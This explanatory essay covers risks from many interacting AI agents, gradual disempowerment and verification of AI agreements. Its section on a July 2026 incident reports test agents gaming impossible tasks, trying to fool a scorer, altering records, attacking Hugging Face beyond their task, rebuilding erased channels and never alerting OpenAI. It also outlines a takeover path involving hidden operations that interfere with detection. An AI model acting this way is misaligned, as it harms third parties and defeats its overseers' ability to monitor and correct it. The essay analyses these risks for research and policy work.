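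They mainly propose having agents work in designed markets with rules that limit the damage a group can do. Separate layers of protection would cover the safety of individual agents, monitoring and legal regulation. The table lists some of the market rules and a difficulty with each.

| Rule | How it would work | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Insulation | Agents reach the outside world only through channels that people control | Useful agents need many such channels, and each is a possible way out |
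| Fees | Agents pay for the congestion, clutter and risk they cause | Someone has to estimate the harm in advance |
| Circuit breakers | Software slows or stops activity when it detects a dangerous pattern | False alarms interrupt useful work |
| Identity | Each agent has a permanent ID that leads to a legal owner | Agents outside the market may have no ID |
| Deposits | Agents lose money if an independent AI judge finds them negligent or malicious | The judge may have the same flaws as the agents |
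| Capability limits | Software isolates a group whose abilities suddenly jump | A slow improvement may not set off the alarm |

Several of these rules would help meet May's condition. Separate markets reduce the number of links, fees discourage agents from reacting to every small change, and circuit breakers give a disturbance time to die out. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can see and regulate what passes between agents more easily than what happens inside one system.

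Rules that require deposits depend on good monitoring. If an agent can gain $100 by cheating and has a 10 per cent chance of getting caught, the deposit must exceed $900 to make cheating unprofitable on average. If the chance is 50 per cent, just over $100 is enough. Weak monitoring therefore requires large deposits, which rich companies can afford more easily than small ones, so rules meant to make widely distributed AI safe could end up concentrating it in rich companies.

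Safe agents may also lose business if safety checks make them slower and more expensive. Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, but this requires customers to value the certificates. Many may not, because much of the harm from unsafe agents falls on other people.

The largest problem is that nobody has to join such a market. An earlier paper, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), classifies agent economies by whether they were designed or arose spontaneously, and by how easily activity crosses their boundaries. A spontaneous economy with open boundaries is AI agents taking part in the ordinary economy, and the paper treats this as the default. The rules would help only if governments or large companies made agents use the designed markets before open ones became established.

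### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents. It meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal system. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files from 8 to 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

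The trouble began with tasks that nobody could complete as instructed, which the test's creators estimate make up 30 to 40 per cent of the total. Agents that got one started looking for ways to cheat, and within hours the group could work out the right answer to any task. But the agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained improperly. They spent most of the following days trying to fool this scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not used one, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

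The agents divided up the work without human direction. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and nine of 30 sampled agents had received work that began with it. The agents also developed signals for claiming a task or stopping another agent's. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but would give the others useful information. METR believes the group did things that one agent of similar ability probably could not have done, however long it ran. But the agents sometimes got in one another's way, and METR found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped.

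The agents in July cooperated, whereas those in GovSim often failed to, even when their survival depended on it. This may be partly because they were sharing different things. A fish that one agent catches is lost to the others, but a way to cheat is just as useful after a thousand agents have copied it. The agents in July also had similar goals and no competing owners. They were newer models too, and one OpenAI researcher noted that they had learned to collaborate in some of their training. The incident shows that AI agents can cooperate on a large scale, but not that they would share something scarce.

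The large number of agents provided almost no protection against bad decisions. When the attack began, 533 agents had been using the message board for at least four hours, and over 90 per cent of them joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one that reasoned that the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. According to Axios, investigators found only a handful of agents that considered alerting OpenAI and none that did so. If each of the 1,200 agents had even a 1 per cent independent chance of raising the alarm, the chance that none would was about one in 170,000.

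A likely reason is that the agents were so alike. About 95 per cent of those in the attack ran the same internal research model, and nearly all the others ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Somebody in a large group will probably expose wrongdoing, which is the useful side of the unilateralist's curse, but a population of near-copies may lose that benefit. There were a few exceptions. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong highlighted one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part, and another that vetoed a plan to deceive people. The second agent had itself found the stolen credentials used against Hugging Face.

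The incident is also a rough test of the rules that Tomašev and colleagues propose. Insulation was already in place and failed because the agents shared one internal system. A fee of a tenth of a cent per message would have cost the whole group about $70, so only much higher fees could have deterred it. A circuit breaker might have worked better, since there was a clear warning on 4 July, when earlier agents sent so much traffic that the system broke down. OpenAI investigated, paused several tests and erased the stored messages on 6 July. It approved new tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were sending messages again. A pause is of limited use if the same agents then return to much the same conditions.

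Human supervisors would have struggled with the volume of messages. Reading all 70,000 at one minute each would take one person about 29 working weeks. METR's team therefore used AI to analyse the records, which cost roughly $400,000 over six days. Its main tool was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. This is direct evidence that similar models can be poor checks on each other.

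The investigators also could not run the main model, and OpenAI chose the dates they could examine. METR and OpenAI agreed to limit the investigation to seven questions. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions. Commenters on LessWrong objected that an investigation on these terms isn't truly independent. The investigation did not determine what the agents would have done in other circumstances or how training had produced their behaviour.

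Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating by single agents six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months the most advanced agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. The operation could then recruit newer models and interfere with the systems meant to detect it.

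Her estimate is a personal judgement about a trend, and the agents in July were trying to pass a test, which is far from attempting a takeover. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the report, says that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But the methods they developed to mislead an automated scorer also altered some of the records that human investigators read. Agents with more dangerous goals could use the same methods and would have more reason not to disclose them.

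### From short tests to lasting societies

The July group lasted less than a week. The agent that founded its message board passed its notes to a newer agent with more time left, which continued the work and directed hundreds of other agents. Short-lived agents can therefore maintain an organisation that outlasts them if they leave records that others can read. Researchers told METR that the models involved had been creating unauthorised message boards since at least May.

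The group was even resilient, quickly rebuilding its means of communication after OpenAI erased it. It declined only when a large share of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, probably because something outside the group shut them down, and Hugging Face cut off the rest a day later. Nothing within the group had stopped the attack. In a distributed world, resilient cooperation among AI agents could therefore threaten people as well as protect them, depending on what the agents are trying to do. In this case, the two companies still controlled the machines the agents needed.

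Other parts of the incident may not carry over to a lasting society. The group had no property to divide, and some of its cooperation depended on members having little to lose. Recruiting agents looked for others that had almost run out of time or expected the scorer to reject them anyway, and urged them to take risks for the rest. An agent that expected to keep running and earn money for its owner might refuse. All the agents also came from one company, so the incident is weak evidence about how agents belonging to rivals would behave. METR mentions reports of similar message boards among other companies' agents, which at least suggests that the habit isn't limited to OpenAI's models.

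Short tests can also miss slow changes in the population. Suppose 1 per cent of agents are greedy and earn more than the others, so people run more copies of them and their number grows by 10 per cent a month relative to the rest. After one month they make up 1.1 per cent of the population, which few tests would detect. After about four years they make up half, without any agent changing its behaviour or any owner deciding to create a greedy society. If safety certificates or deposits made restrained agents more profitable instead, the same process would increase their share.

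Hammond and colleagues recommend testing agents with many different partners, simulating which kinds of agents spread, and comparing the results with how the agents behave in real use. The most informative tests of whether a society of agents can last would combine models from several developers, give them owners with competing interests, and let successful agents multiply. Researchers could then add a minority of greedy agents or remove the agents that coordinate the others, and measure whether the group recovers and whether people can still stop it.

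## Competition that erodes human influence without a crash

Selection can act on companies and governments much as it acts on software agents. If organisations that hand decisions to AI grow faster than those that keep people in charge, AI will end up making most decisions, without anyone planning it or any AI system trying to take over. Competition alone could therefore cause gradual disempowerment, even in a world that stays orderly.

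Suppose two groups of companies start at the same size. In one, people make all the important decisions, and the group grows by 2 per cent a year. In the other, AI makes those decisions, and the group grows by 7 per cent. After 50 years the human-run group is 2.7 times its original size and the AI-run group 29 times, so the human-run group makes up about 8 per cent of the total. After a century it makes up less than 1 per cent. No human-run company has had to shrink, and the owners may think they have done well.

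A lasting difference in growth matters more than the starting point. Even a human-run group that began with 90 per cent of the total would hold only 45 per cent after 50 years. The table shows how far ownership, redistribution or law could change the original example.

| Policy | Human-run group's share after 50 years |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| The human-run group invests a quarter of its starting wealth in AI-run companies | 24% |
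| The human-run group receives 1% of the AI-run group's wealth every year | 26% |
| A law slows the AI-run group's growth to 3% a year | 38% |

A yearly transfer of 2.5 per cent would keep the two groups equal indefinitely. But transfers and laws become harder to introduce as the AI-run group gains more money to spend opposing them.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose much more than market share. They contend that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also cannot function without people, so whoever runs them has a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

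In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of output. Companies pay workers, workers buy what they want, and companies make more of it. If AI did the work, most of that money would no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue. Its rulers need little tax from their citizens, so they have less reason to give them a say, and they can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. AI could remove another check on rulers. Soldiers and police officers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated force might follow any order.

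Ideas have also depended on people, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI can now help ideas spread. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. People wrote about it online, their posts became training data, and it turned out that models from other companies could easily adopt the same persona. Kulveit and colleagues think Sydney did little harm, but they see it as an early example of a cultural pattern that spreads partly because machines can easily reproduce it.

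Competition is the main reason to hand work to AI, but there are others. Employers pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, and most of these don't apply to AI. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would leave employers with fewer skilled applicants.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that if the state taxed AI and paid everyone an income, the problem would move from the economy to the state. Citizens who once funded their government would depend on its payments, which would reduce their leverage over it and increase its leverage over them. The yearly transfer in the example above would therefore last only as long as the state had some reason other than pressure from citizens to keep paying.

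Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people grow richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which now produce more elaborate art for wider audiences but have little influence within the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, AI outbids people for land and energy, and businesses stop making things that people need, while official statistics show a boom. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path, in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses that leave people unable to afford necessities.

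An orderly loss of human influence could still lead to global instability. Kulveit and colleagues cite the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who suggests that many small harms from AI could weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch (2021) tells a story in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine is responsible. Companies buy AI software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. It works so well that managers can let it run their staff, and companies that don't automate fall behind. The most automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing start to trade mainly with one another, because automated companies negotiate faster. Together they form a "production web" that can run without outside suppliers.

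At first, people get plenty of cheap goods. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and courts see no harm because prices are low. By the time people realise that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies then gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need.

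Critch retells the story with different details to show how little they matter. AI might replace engineers before managers, or banks might automate instead of being bypassed. In one version, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract business and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to relax theirs or fall behind. The story always ends the same way because competition keeps rewarding whoever produces faster. Critch concludes that making each AI system safe is necessary but probably not enough, and that people must also reduce the competitive pressure or find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another.

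The weakest step in the story is the one from companies being productive to their customers dying. If a company's AI served its shareholders, it would buy them food and clean air when these became scarce, because shareholders must be alive to benefit from profits. The story therefore works only if some of the AI systems are at least slightly misaligned, or if their owners can't agree on limits that they all want. For example, a board might be happy with its automated chief executive but tell it to stop asking for approval because rival boards have already done the same. Every board might prefer that all of them kept checking, but expect to fall behind if it were the only one to do so.

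According to Kulveit and colleagues, Critch's personal estimate in 2024 was a 50 per cent chance of human extinction through this kind of gradual loss of control. The scenario shows how an orderly economy could end in disaster, but it gives no way to calculate how likely that is.

### Why incomes might fall towards subsistence

People would lose influence more quickly if they could no longer earn a living. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) explains how copying could cause this. His example is a contract lawyer who is an "upload", his earlier name for the brain copies in *The Age of Em*. She is willing to make another copy of herself whenever the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. Lenders would pay for the new computer and recover their money from the copy's wages. Even if most uploads refused, a few willing ones could keep copying until lawyers' pay fell to the lowest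 any upload lawyer would accept. Many of the original lawyers would be out of work, and a large share of those still working could be copies of one person.

Hanson later told Gizmodo that competition would push an upload's wage down to the cost of its hardware, plus its share of the cost of training, plus whatever it took to get two productive uploads to compete for the job. Suppose the hardware costs $2,000 a year and 10,000 copies share a training bill of $1 million. Training adds only $100 per copy, so the wage could fall to little more than $2,000 a year. That would cover an upload's costs but not food and housing for a person in a rich country.

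This is the trap Thomas Malthus described in 1798, in which population grows faster than output until most people can barely survive. According to an essay on the economics website Econlib, Malthus's model has failed for centuries when applied to biological humans but is much more convincing for minds that can be copied like software. Factories could make new workers as fast as they could make computers, and the copies wouldn't need 20 years of childhood and training.

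Wages might rise for a long time before they fell. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, explains that machines make people more productive at the jobs machines can't do, but also take over more and more jobs. Suppose an economy has 100 machines per worker, each as good as a person at the tasks it can do, and buyers spend equally on every task. If machines can do a share *a* of the tasks, output per worker is

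(100/a)^a × (1/(1 − a))^(1 − a)

and workers earn a share 1 − a of it. The table gives the wage as a multiple of what it was before automation.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 10 | 50% |
| 80% | 13 | 20% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 10% |
| 99% | 1 | 1% |

When machines can do 80 per cent of tasks, wages are about 13 times as high as before automation, but workers receive only a fifth of all income. Rising pay is therefore poor evidence that people are keeping their economic influence.

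In this example wages fall back to their original level but no further. They could fall below it if many more machines had to share a fixed amount of land and energy. If land and energy account for a third of costs in the standard economic model, a thousandfold increase in machine labour cuts the wage to a tenth of its previous level, unless better technology offsets this. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* predicts that technology will hold wages up for a while, and perhaps even raise them. But it calls wages below subsistence "highly plausible" in the long run, because technological progress will probably slow while land and energy remain limited.

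Low wages don't necessarily mean poverty. Hanson expects total wealth to rise and thinks that accepting uploads, or at worst taxing them, would leave everyone better off than delaying or segregating them. People who owned shares or land could live very well without working. The danger is greatest for people who have only their labour to sell, who make up most of the world's population.

Such competition could also be bad for the machines. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests employers might often copy a mind for one job and then switch it off. He adds that the welfare of the machines could matter more than that of the relatively few humans. It is unclear whether the machines would be happy, since competition might favour minds that enjoy working all the time. Kulveit and colleagues cite Bostrom's worry about a "Disneyland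 with no children", a civilisation that keeps growing but has optimised consciousness away.

### Whether people could copy the winning strategy

All this assumes that organisations that serve people grow more slowly than those that don't. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) examines the contrary assumption that a group of humans could gain about as much influence over the long-run future as an unaligned AI with similar resources, by doing something analogous to whatever it does. If an unaligned AI could get rich by building factories in space, people could tell their own aligned AI to do the same. Everyone's resources would then grow at the same rate, so if people started with 90 per cent, they would keep 90 per cent.

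The name comes from a proof about certain games in which an extra move never hurts, such as noughts and crosses. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, so both would win, which is impossible. Competition for the future is much less symmetrical, and Christiano offers the idea as an assumption to use in arguments, not as a fact. Wei Dai, commenting on his post, suggests that people should try to make the assumption true.

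The assumption separates Christiano's view from Critch's story. If an aligned company can automate, trade and invest as efficiently as any other, competition doesn't force it to abandon its owners. It only has to grow as fast as its rivals, and it can spend the proceeds on people later.

Copying could still fail in several ways:

- *Alignment may have a continuing cost.* A single loss of 10 per cent of their resources would only reduce people's share from 90 to 89 per cent. If aligned AI grew 2 per cent a year and its rivals 3 per cent, people's share would drop to 85 per cent after 50 years and 77 per cent after a century.
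- *People may not be able to use some strategies safely.* Humans need clean air and food, so they can't copy a rival that profits from destroying the environment without harming themselves.
- *People may not understand the best strategies.* Wei Dai argues that an AI that respects its users' wishes will also respect their mistakes, and that rivals could exploit those mistakes.
- *People may care less about the distant future.* Christiano thinks this would give unaligned AI a one-time advantage, but Wei Dai replies that even a one-time loss could cost much of the future's value.
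- *People may give their resources away.* Christiano worries that some will hand control to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. This is worse than dropping out of the competition, because it makes the other side larger.

Christiano answers the objection about mistakes by saying that he means broad wishes. A user might ask an AI to make money and keep the user in control of it, leaving the details to the AI. Wei Dai suspects that Christiano relies on narrow, easily checked wishes when arguing that such an AI is safe, and on broad ones when arguing that it can compete. Christiano denies this and says that in both cases he means what users would want after careful thought. They did not settle the matter, which is hard because people can't easily tell whether they still control a plan they don't understand.

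The assumption also leaves largely open how influence is divided among people. Copying a strategy takes resources, and most people's main resource is their ability to work. If AI makes that ability nearly worthless, they will have little left to invest, even if aligned AI works perfectly for people who own capital. Humanity could keep 90 per cent of all influence while a few thousand owners held almost all of that share.

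### Whether people would notice and correct the drift

A government could ask an aligned AI adviser whether a new policy would leave citizens with less say, and voters could ask their own advisers whether to believe the answer. This might warn people in time, but a warning isn't enough if whoever acts on it alone falls behind. The board that wants more human oversight already knows what is happening and needs its rivals to agree to the same limits. Advisers would help most if they made such agreements easier to reach and check. Kulveit and colleagues propose tools for bargaining, along with better forecasting and AI delegates that represent people's interests.

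They would also have to help early. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Christiano said that people would eventually be unable to reverse the changes, because AI systems would by then do most of the world's work and almost no one doing that work would want the changes reversed. People would have no other workforce to turn to, and the automated system could stop them.

In the preliminary paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that states have restrained competition only partially and at considerable cost. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes speculated that technology would reduce the working week to 15 hours within a century. Output per hour has since grown about eightfold, but people still work about 30 hours a week or more. Dasdan blames competition, because a company that cuts hours while its rivals expand output loses business. He thinks European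 labour rules have only partly overcome this pressure and have weakened over time.

The same history can support a more hopeful reading. Dasdan cites research showing that annual working hours in industrialised countries fell from over 3,000 in 1870 to about 1,800 in 2000, and that regulation explains most of the difference in hours between Europe and the United States. So workers gained much more free time while companies and countries were competing hard. But workers had leverage because they could strike and their governments needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove this leverage, so the precedent suggests that people should secure protective laws while they still have it.

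Such laws would also need to cover many countries. Hanson told Gizmodo that minimum wages for uploads could harm the places that adopted them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the countries where people have the least power could end up with the strongest economies, so they regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps. Military rivalry makes agreement even harder. But the size of the disadvantage matters a lot. In the example with two groups of companies, a gap of one percentage point leaves the careful side with 38 per cent after 50 years, which may be enough time to negotiate.

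People might also continue to own the AI companies, directly or through pension funds, and could then profit from automation without working. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge (2025), who doubts that ownership would preserve people's power when technology is changing fast. England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution rich and influential but lost ground to entrepreneurs. Aristocrats had most of their wealth in land, whereas a modern investor can buy a small part of every large company without guessing which will succeed. However, shares give people influence only if managers obey shareholders and courts enforce shareholders' rights, and a state that no longer needed its citizens might eventually stop protecting their property.

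*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption may not hold, because AI companies need customers, stable power supplies and governments that enforce contracts. Mass unemployment or political unrest could cut off the money and electricity that AI development needs. An interruption might give people time to recover their influence, but it might also bring the kind of crash that accounts of gradual decline leave out.

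### What to measure

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence directly. The table lists some of their indicators and a problem with each.

| Area | Proposed indicators | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of national output, unsupervised spending by AI, share of major corporate decisions that AI makes | A manager may sign a decision that AI in effect made |
| Culture | Share of popular content that people create, number and depth of relationships with AI | People and AI produce much content together |
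| State | Complexity of laws, use of AI in courts and security forces, whether democratic processes still affect policy | Many laws were incomprehensible before AI |

Labour's share of income is the easiest indicator to find, but it is hard to interpret. Kulveit and colleagues say it has stayed near 60 per cent in the United States for over a century, while Dasdan cites studies from 2013 and 2014 that found a decline worldwide. AI did very little work then, so a falling share can have other causes. AI's share of output would be more informative, but statisticians would first have to separate income from AI and other capital income.

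Another useful test is whether people could take back the decisions they have handed to AI. A ministry could switch off its AI systems for a week each year and see whether its staff could still pay benefits and answer appeals. If they managed it one year but not the next, the ministry would have become dependent on AI, even if citizens had noticed no change in the service.

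## What would make cooperation hold

A company that wants more human oversight, or a state that wants a slower race, needs its rivals to accept the same limits and keep to them. Self-interested rivals will do so only if they would lose more than they gained by breaking the agreement. That depends on how soon the others would notice a violation and whether they could still respond effectively.

### Patience, detection and the last round

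Suppose two powers play a prisoner's dilemma round after round. Each gets R when both hold back and P when both race, and a power that races alone gets T, the temptation to cheat. Both hold back until they catch the other cheating, then race forever. Let d be the weight a power gives to the next round compared with this one, so that at d = 0.9 a payoff one round away counts for 90 per cent as much as the same payoff now. Holding back forever is worth

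R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d)

A power whose cheating goes unnoticed for k rounds gets T in each of them and P ever after, which is worth

[T(1 − d^k) + P d^k] / (1 − d)

Holding back is at least as good as cheating if

d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. Since d^k is the weight a cheater gives today to the round in which punishment begins, each power must care at least half as much about that round as about the present one. This requires a d of at least 0.5 if the other side sees the cheating at once and at least 0.84 if it takes four rounds, so faster detection can make up for governments being less patient.

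Punishment also requires that the cheater can still be punished. Suppose each unnoticed round of cheating has a chance r of bringing a permanent victory, after which the cheater gets 5 in every later round whatever the loser does. The condition becomes

(d(1 − r))^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

| Rounds before anyone notices | Lowest d if cheating can't win for good | Lowest d if r is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
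| 4 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 14 | 0.95 | No value is high enough |

If a single successful defection is certain to end the game, r is 1, the left-hand side is zero and the threat of punishment fails however patient the powers are. An agreement can also break down if both sides know when the game will end. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both cheat then. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Powers that expect superintelligence to settle everything by a known date are close to this situation.

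### Checking promises through chips

Better monitoring would reduce k and give a cheater fewer chances to win before anyone noticed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the monitor into AI chips. Each chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that can read all the data and instructions going in and out of the chip. This processor could sign a statement that a model took less than a certain amount of computing to train, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its secret signing key and could also destroy the chip.

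Rival states would have to trust the device before they could trust its signatures. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that the states could design it together in the open, or that each of two blocs could supply its own processor and the device would lock if the processors disagreed. Inspectors would watch the factories, register the chips and examine a random sample. If they examined one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 sabotaged devices at that stage.

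States could use the devices only to verify what others were doing, or program them to refuse forbidden work. In either case, Aarne and Petrie argue, two equal powers will keep to an agreement if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

U(W) is the value of winning an AI race, on a scale where keeping the agreement is worth 1 and both losing the race and a catastrophe are worth 0. P(doom) is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and P(W | D) is the chance that whoever cheats first wins. If U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 10 per cent, the agreement is stable as long as P(W | D) is below 74 per cent. The table gives this limit for other values.

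| Value of winning | P(doom) = 10% | P(doom) = 30% | P(doom) = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 95% | Always stable |
| 2 | 56% | 71% | Stable unless the cheater is certain to win |
| 3 | 37% | 48% | 67% |
| 10 | 11% | 14% | 20% |

If equal powers noticed cheating immediately, the first cheater would have about a 50 per cent chance of winning. If the limit is lower than that, even perfect monitoring can't sustain the agreement. Aarne and Petrie set U(W) at 1.5 as a compromise. They say a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size would put it between 2 and 10, and in most of that range the agreement fails unless a race would be extremely dangerous.

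They also claim that if P(doom) is greater than 1/U(W), the agreement is stable however likely the cheater is to win. But their own condition puts the threshold at 1 − 1/U(W), which equals 1/U(W) only when U(W) is 2. If winning is worth 10, the chance of catastrophe would have to exceed 90 per cent, not 10 per cent.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe makes the agreement look somewhat more stable than it would be. If losing without a catastrophe were worth 0.3, the limit of 74 per cent would fall to 68. A state that is ahead may also refuse to join. With an 80 per cent chance of winning, it would expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, from a race and 1 from the agreement. To persuade it to join, its rival would have to offer concessions worth another 8 per cent.

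If the devices only verify, every state keeps a large stock of unrestricted chips, and a breakdown could set off a sudden race to use them. If the devices enforce rules, a state that secretly evades them gains a bigger advantage, because its rivals must still follow them, and a single software flaw might free a huge number of chips at once. Neither kind of device controls the chips that people already own, and as training gets cheaper, those chips will be able to do more of the work the agreement was meant to limit. Petrie and colleagues accept that the devices could govern only the most advanced AI, and that early versions may have to compromise on security.

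### The same tools can enforce threats

A device that lets a state bind itself to a promise may also let it bind itself to a threat. Suppose two states are dividing a gain of 10, and one irreversibly programs its systems to start a ruinous race unless it gets 8. The other is better off accepting 2 than refusing and getting nothing. If both states make this threat at the same time, their demands add up to 16 and both get nothing.

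Chips that need regular approval, as in Buterin's proposal for weekly signatures, create a similar opportunity. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring an update about every three months. If every major state has to sign each update, any one of them can demand payment for its signature. Aarne and Petrie are particularly worried about a state that has already found a way around the controls on its own chips, because it could disable other states' chips by withholding its signature.

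The obvious remedies have drawbacks. If any one state can extend the old rules, no state can extract concessions by refusing to sign, but a state could publicly accept stricter rules and secretly keep some data centres on the old ones. If two out of three states must agree, two can act together against the third. Chips could instead fall back on a fixed list of permitted uses when the rules expire, so that a refusal to sign would do less damage, but Aarne and Petrie expect this to be very hard to build into early versions. They also point out that some people might welcome a veto, since a weaker state could use it to demand a fair share of the benefits or stricter safety measures.

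### Convincing a rival that you will hold back

Verification lets rivals see what a state is doing now, but they may be more afraid of what it would do after winning. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could persuade other states that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. States that believed this would have less reason to attack first.

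Spending money is a poor way for the United States to show good faith. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 10 to a peaceful United States and 60 to an aggressive one, which also gains the chance to conquer its rivals later. The aggressive state would pay any price the peaceful one would, so rivals learn nothing from the payment. A useful signal has to either cost an aggressive state more than a peaceful one or take away the state's ability to attack.

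| Signal | What it is meant to secure | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises, and laws that require Congress to be consulted before a first strike | Leaders who break their word lose support at home and abroad | A state that has already won may not care |
| Escrow: keeping AI chips in a foreign country that can seize or destroy them | Aggression means losing the chips | Conquest may be worth more than the chips, or the state may take them back by force |
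| Active shields: weapons that fire only in response to an attack | The weapons can't carry out a first strike | Engineers have to define an attack in terms a machine can detect |
| AI systems that refuse to help with conquest | Leaders can't use those systems to attack | Users often find ways around refusals, and there may be a secret model |

In the example above, the escrow would have to be worth more than the 50 that conquest is worth. If there were an 80 per cent chance that the United States would lose the chips, the chips would have to be worth at least 62.5. But a deposit that seems enormous today could be trivial to a country whose economy AI had multiplied many times. Patell and Guest call this the "power shift" problem. They also describe a "type shift" problem, in which a government that sincerely intends restraint is replaced, or changes its mind once domination becomes possible.

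Rivals will rarely be certain that they face the worst case, which makes them easier to reassure. Suppose a rival sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can bring a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States will get that advantage if it is possible, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States will use it for conquest if it does. The rival then sees a 12.5 per cent chance of conquest overall. Signals that cut the third estimate to 20 per cent would reduce the overall chance to 5 per cent, which might be enough to prevent an attack. The reassurance also has to last only until the rival catches up. But some signals could backfire. If the Pentagon suddenly rewrote its rules on autonomous weapons, for example, rivals might conclude that it was close to a breakthrough.

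### Larger gains

Another way to protect an agreement is to make winning less attractive than sharing. In a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler argued that very large gains from AI could do this. If AI can make everyone far richer, rivals can stop fighting over shares and still get most of what they want. The talk's title refers to the *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

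The argument depends on how much a power values more wealth once it is already rich. Suppose two powers each hold 50 units, and AI could multiply the total of 100 by a thousand. They can share the result equally, or one can try to take everything and be left with a single unit if it fails. If every doubling of wealth is worth the same, the gamble is worth taking only with at least a 94 per cent chance of winning. Without any growth, 85 per cent would be enough. If every unit is worth the same, a chance of about 50 per cent is enough with or without growth.

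Under the assumption about doubling, winning is worth about 1.06 in Aarne and Petrie's terms. With a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the agreement would then be stable even if a cheater were certain to win, because a safe victory would add so little. This small gain from winning is one of the few supports for cooperation that still works when one defection can end the game.

Drexler's argument fails if governments care more about rank or security than about wealth. A state that owns half of an enormous economy may still fear what a rival could do with the other half. The gains also lie in the future, and a state that pulls ahead may not share them. The argument is therefore stronger if rivals receive some benefits early, such as access to the leader's models, or own part of the companies that will produce the later ones.

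### AI-assisted bargaining

Parties may miss a deal that would benefit all of them because arranging it takes too much time and money. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining took no time or money, people would reach an efficient result whoever held the legal rights at the start. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) that AI agents could make such bargaining practical for large groups. Each person's agent would represent its owner's preferences, find the other people affected, and negotiate and record a deal.

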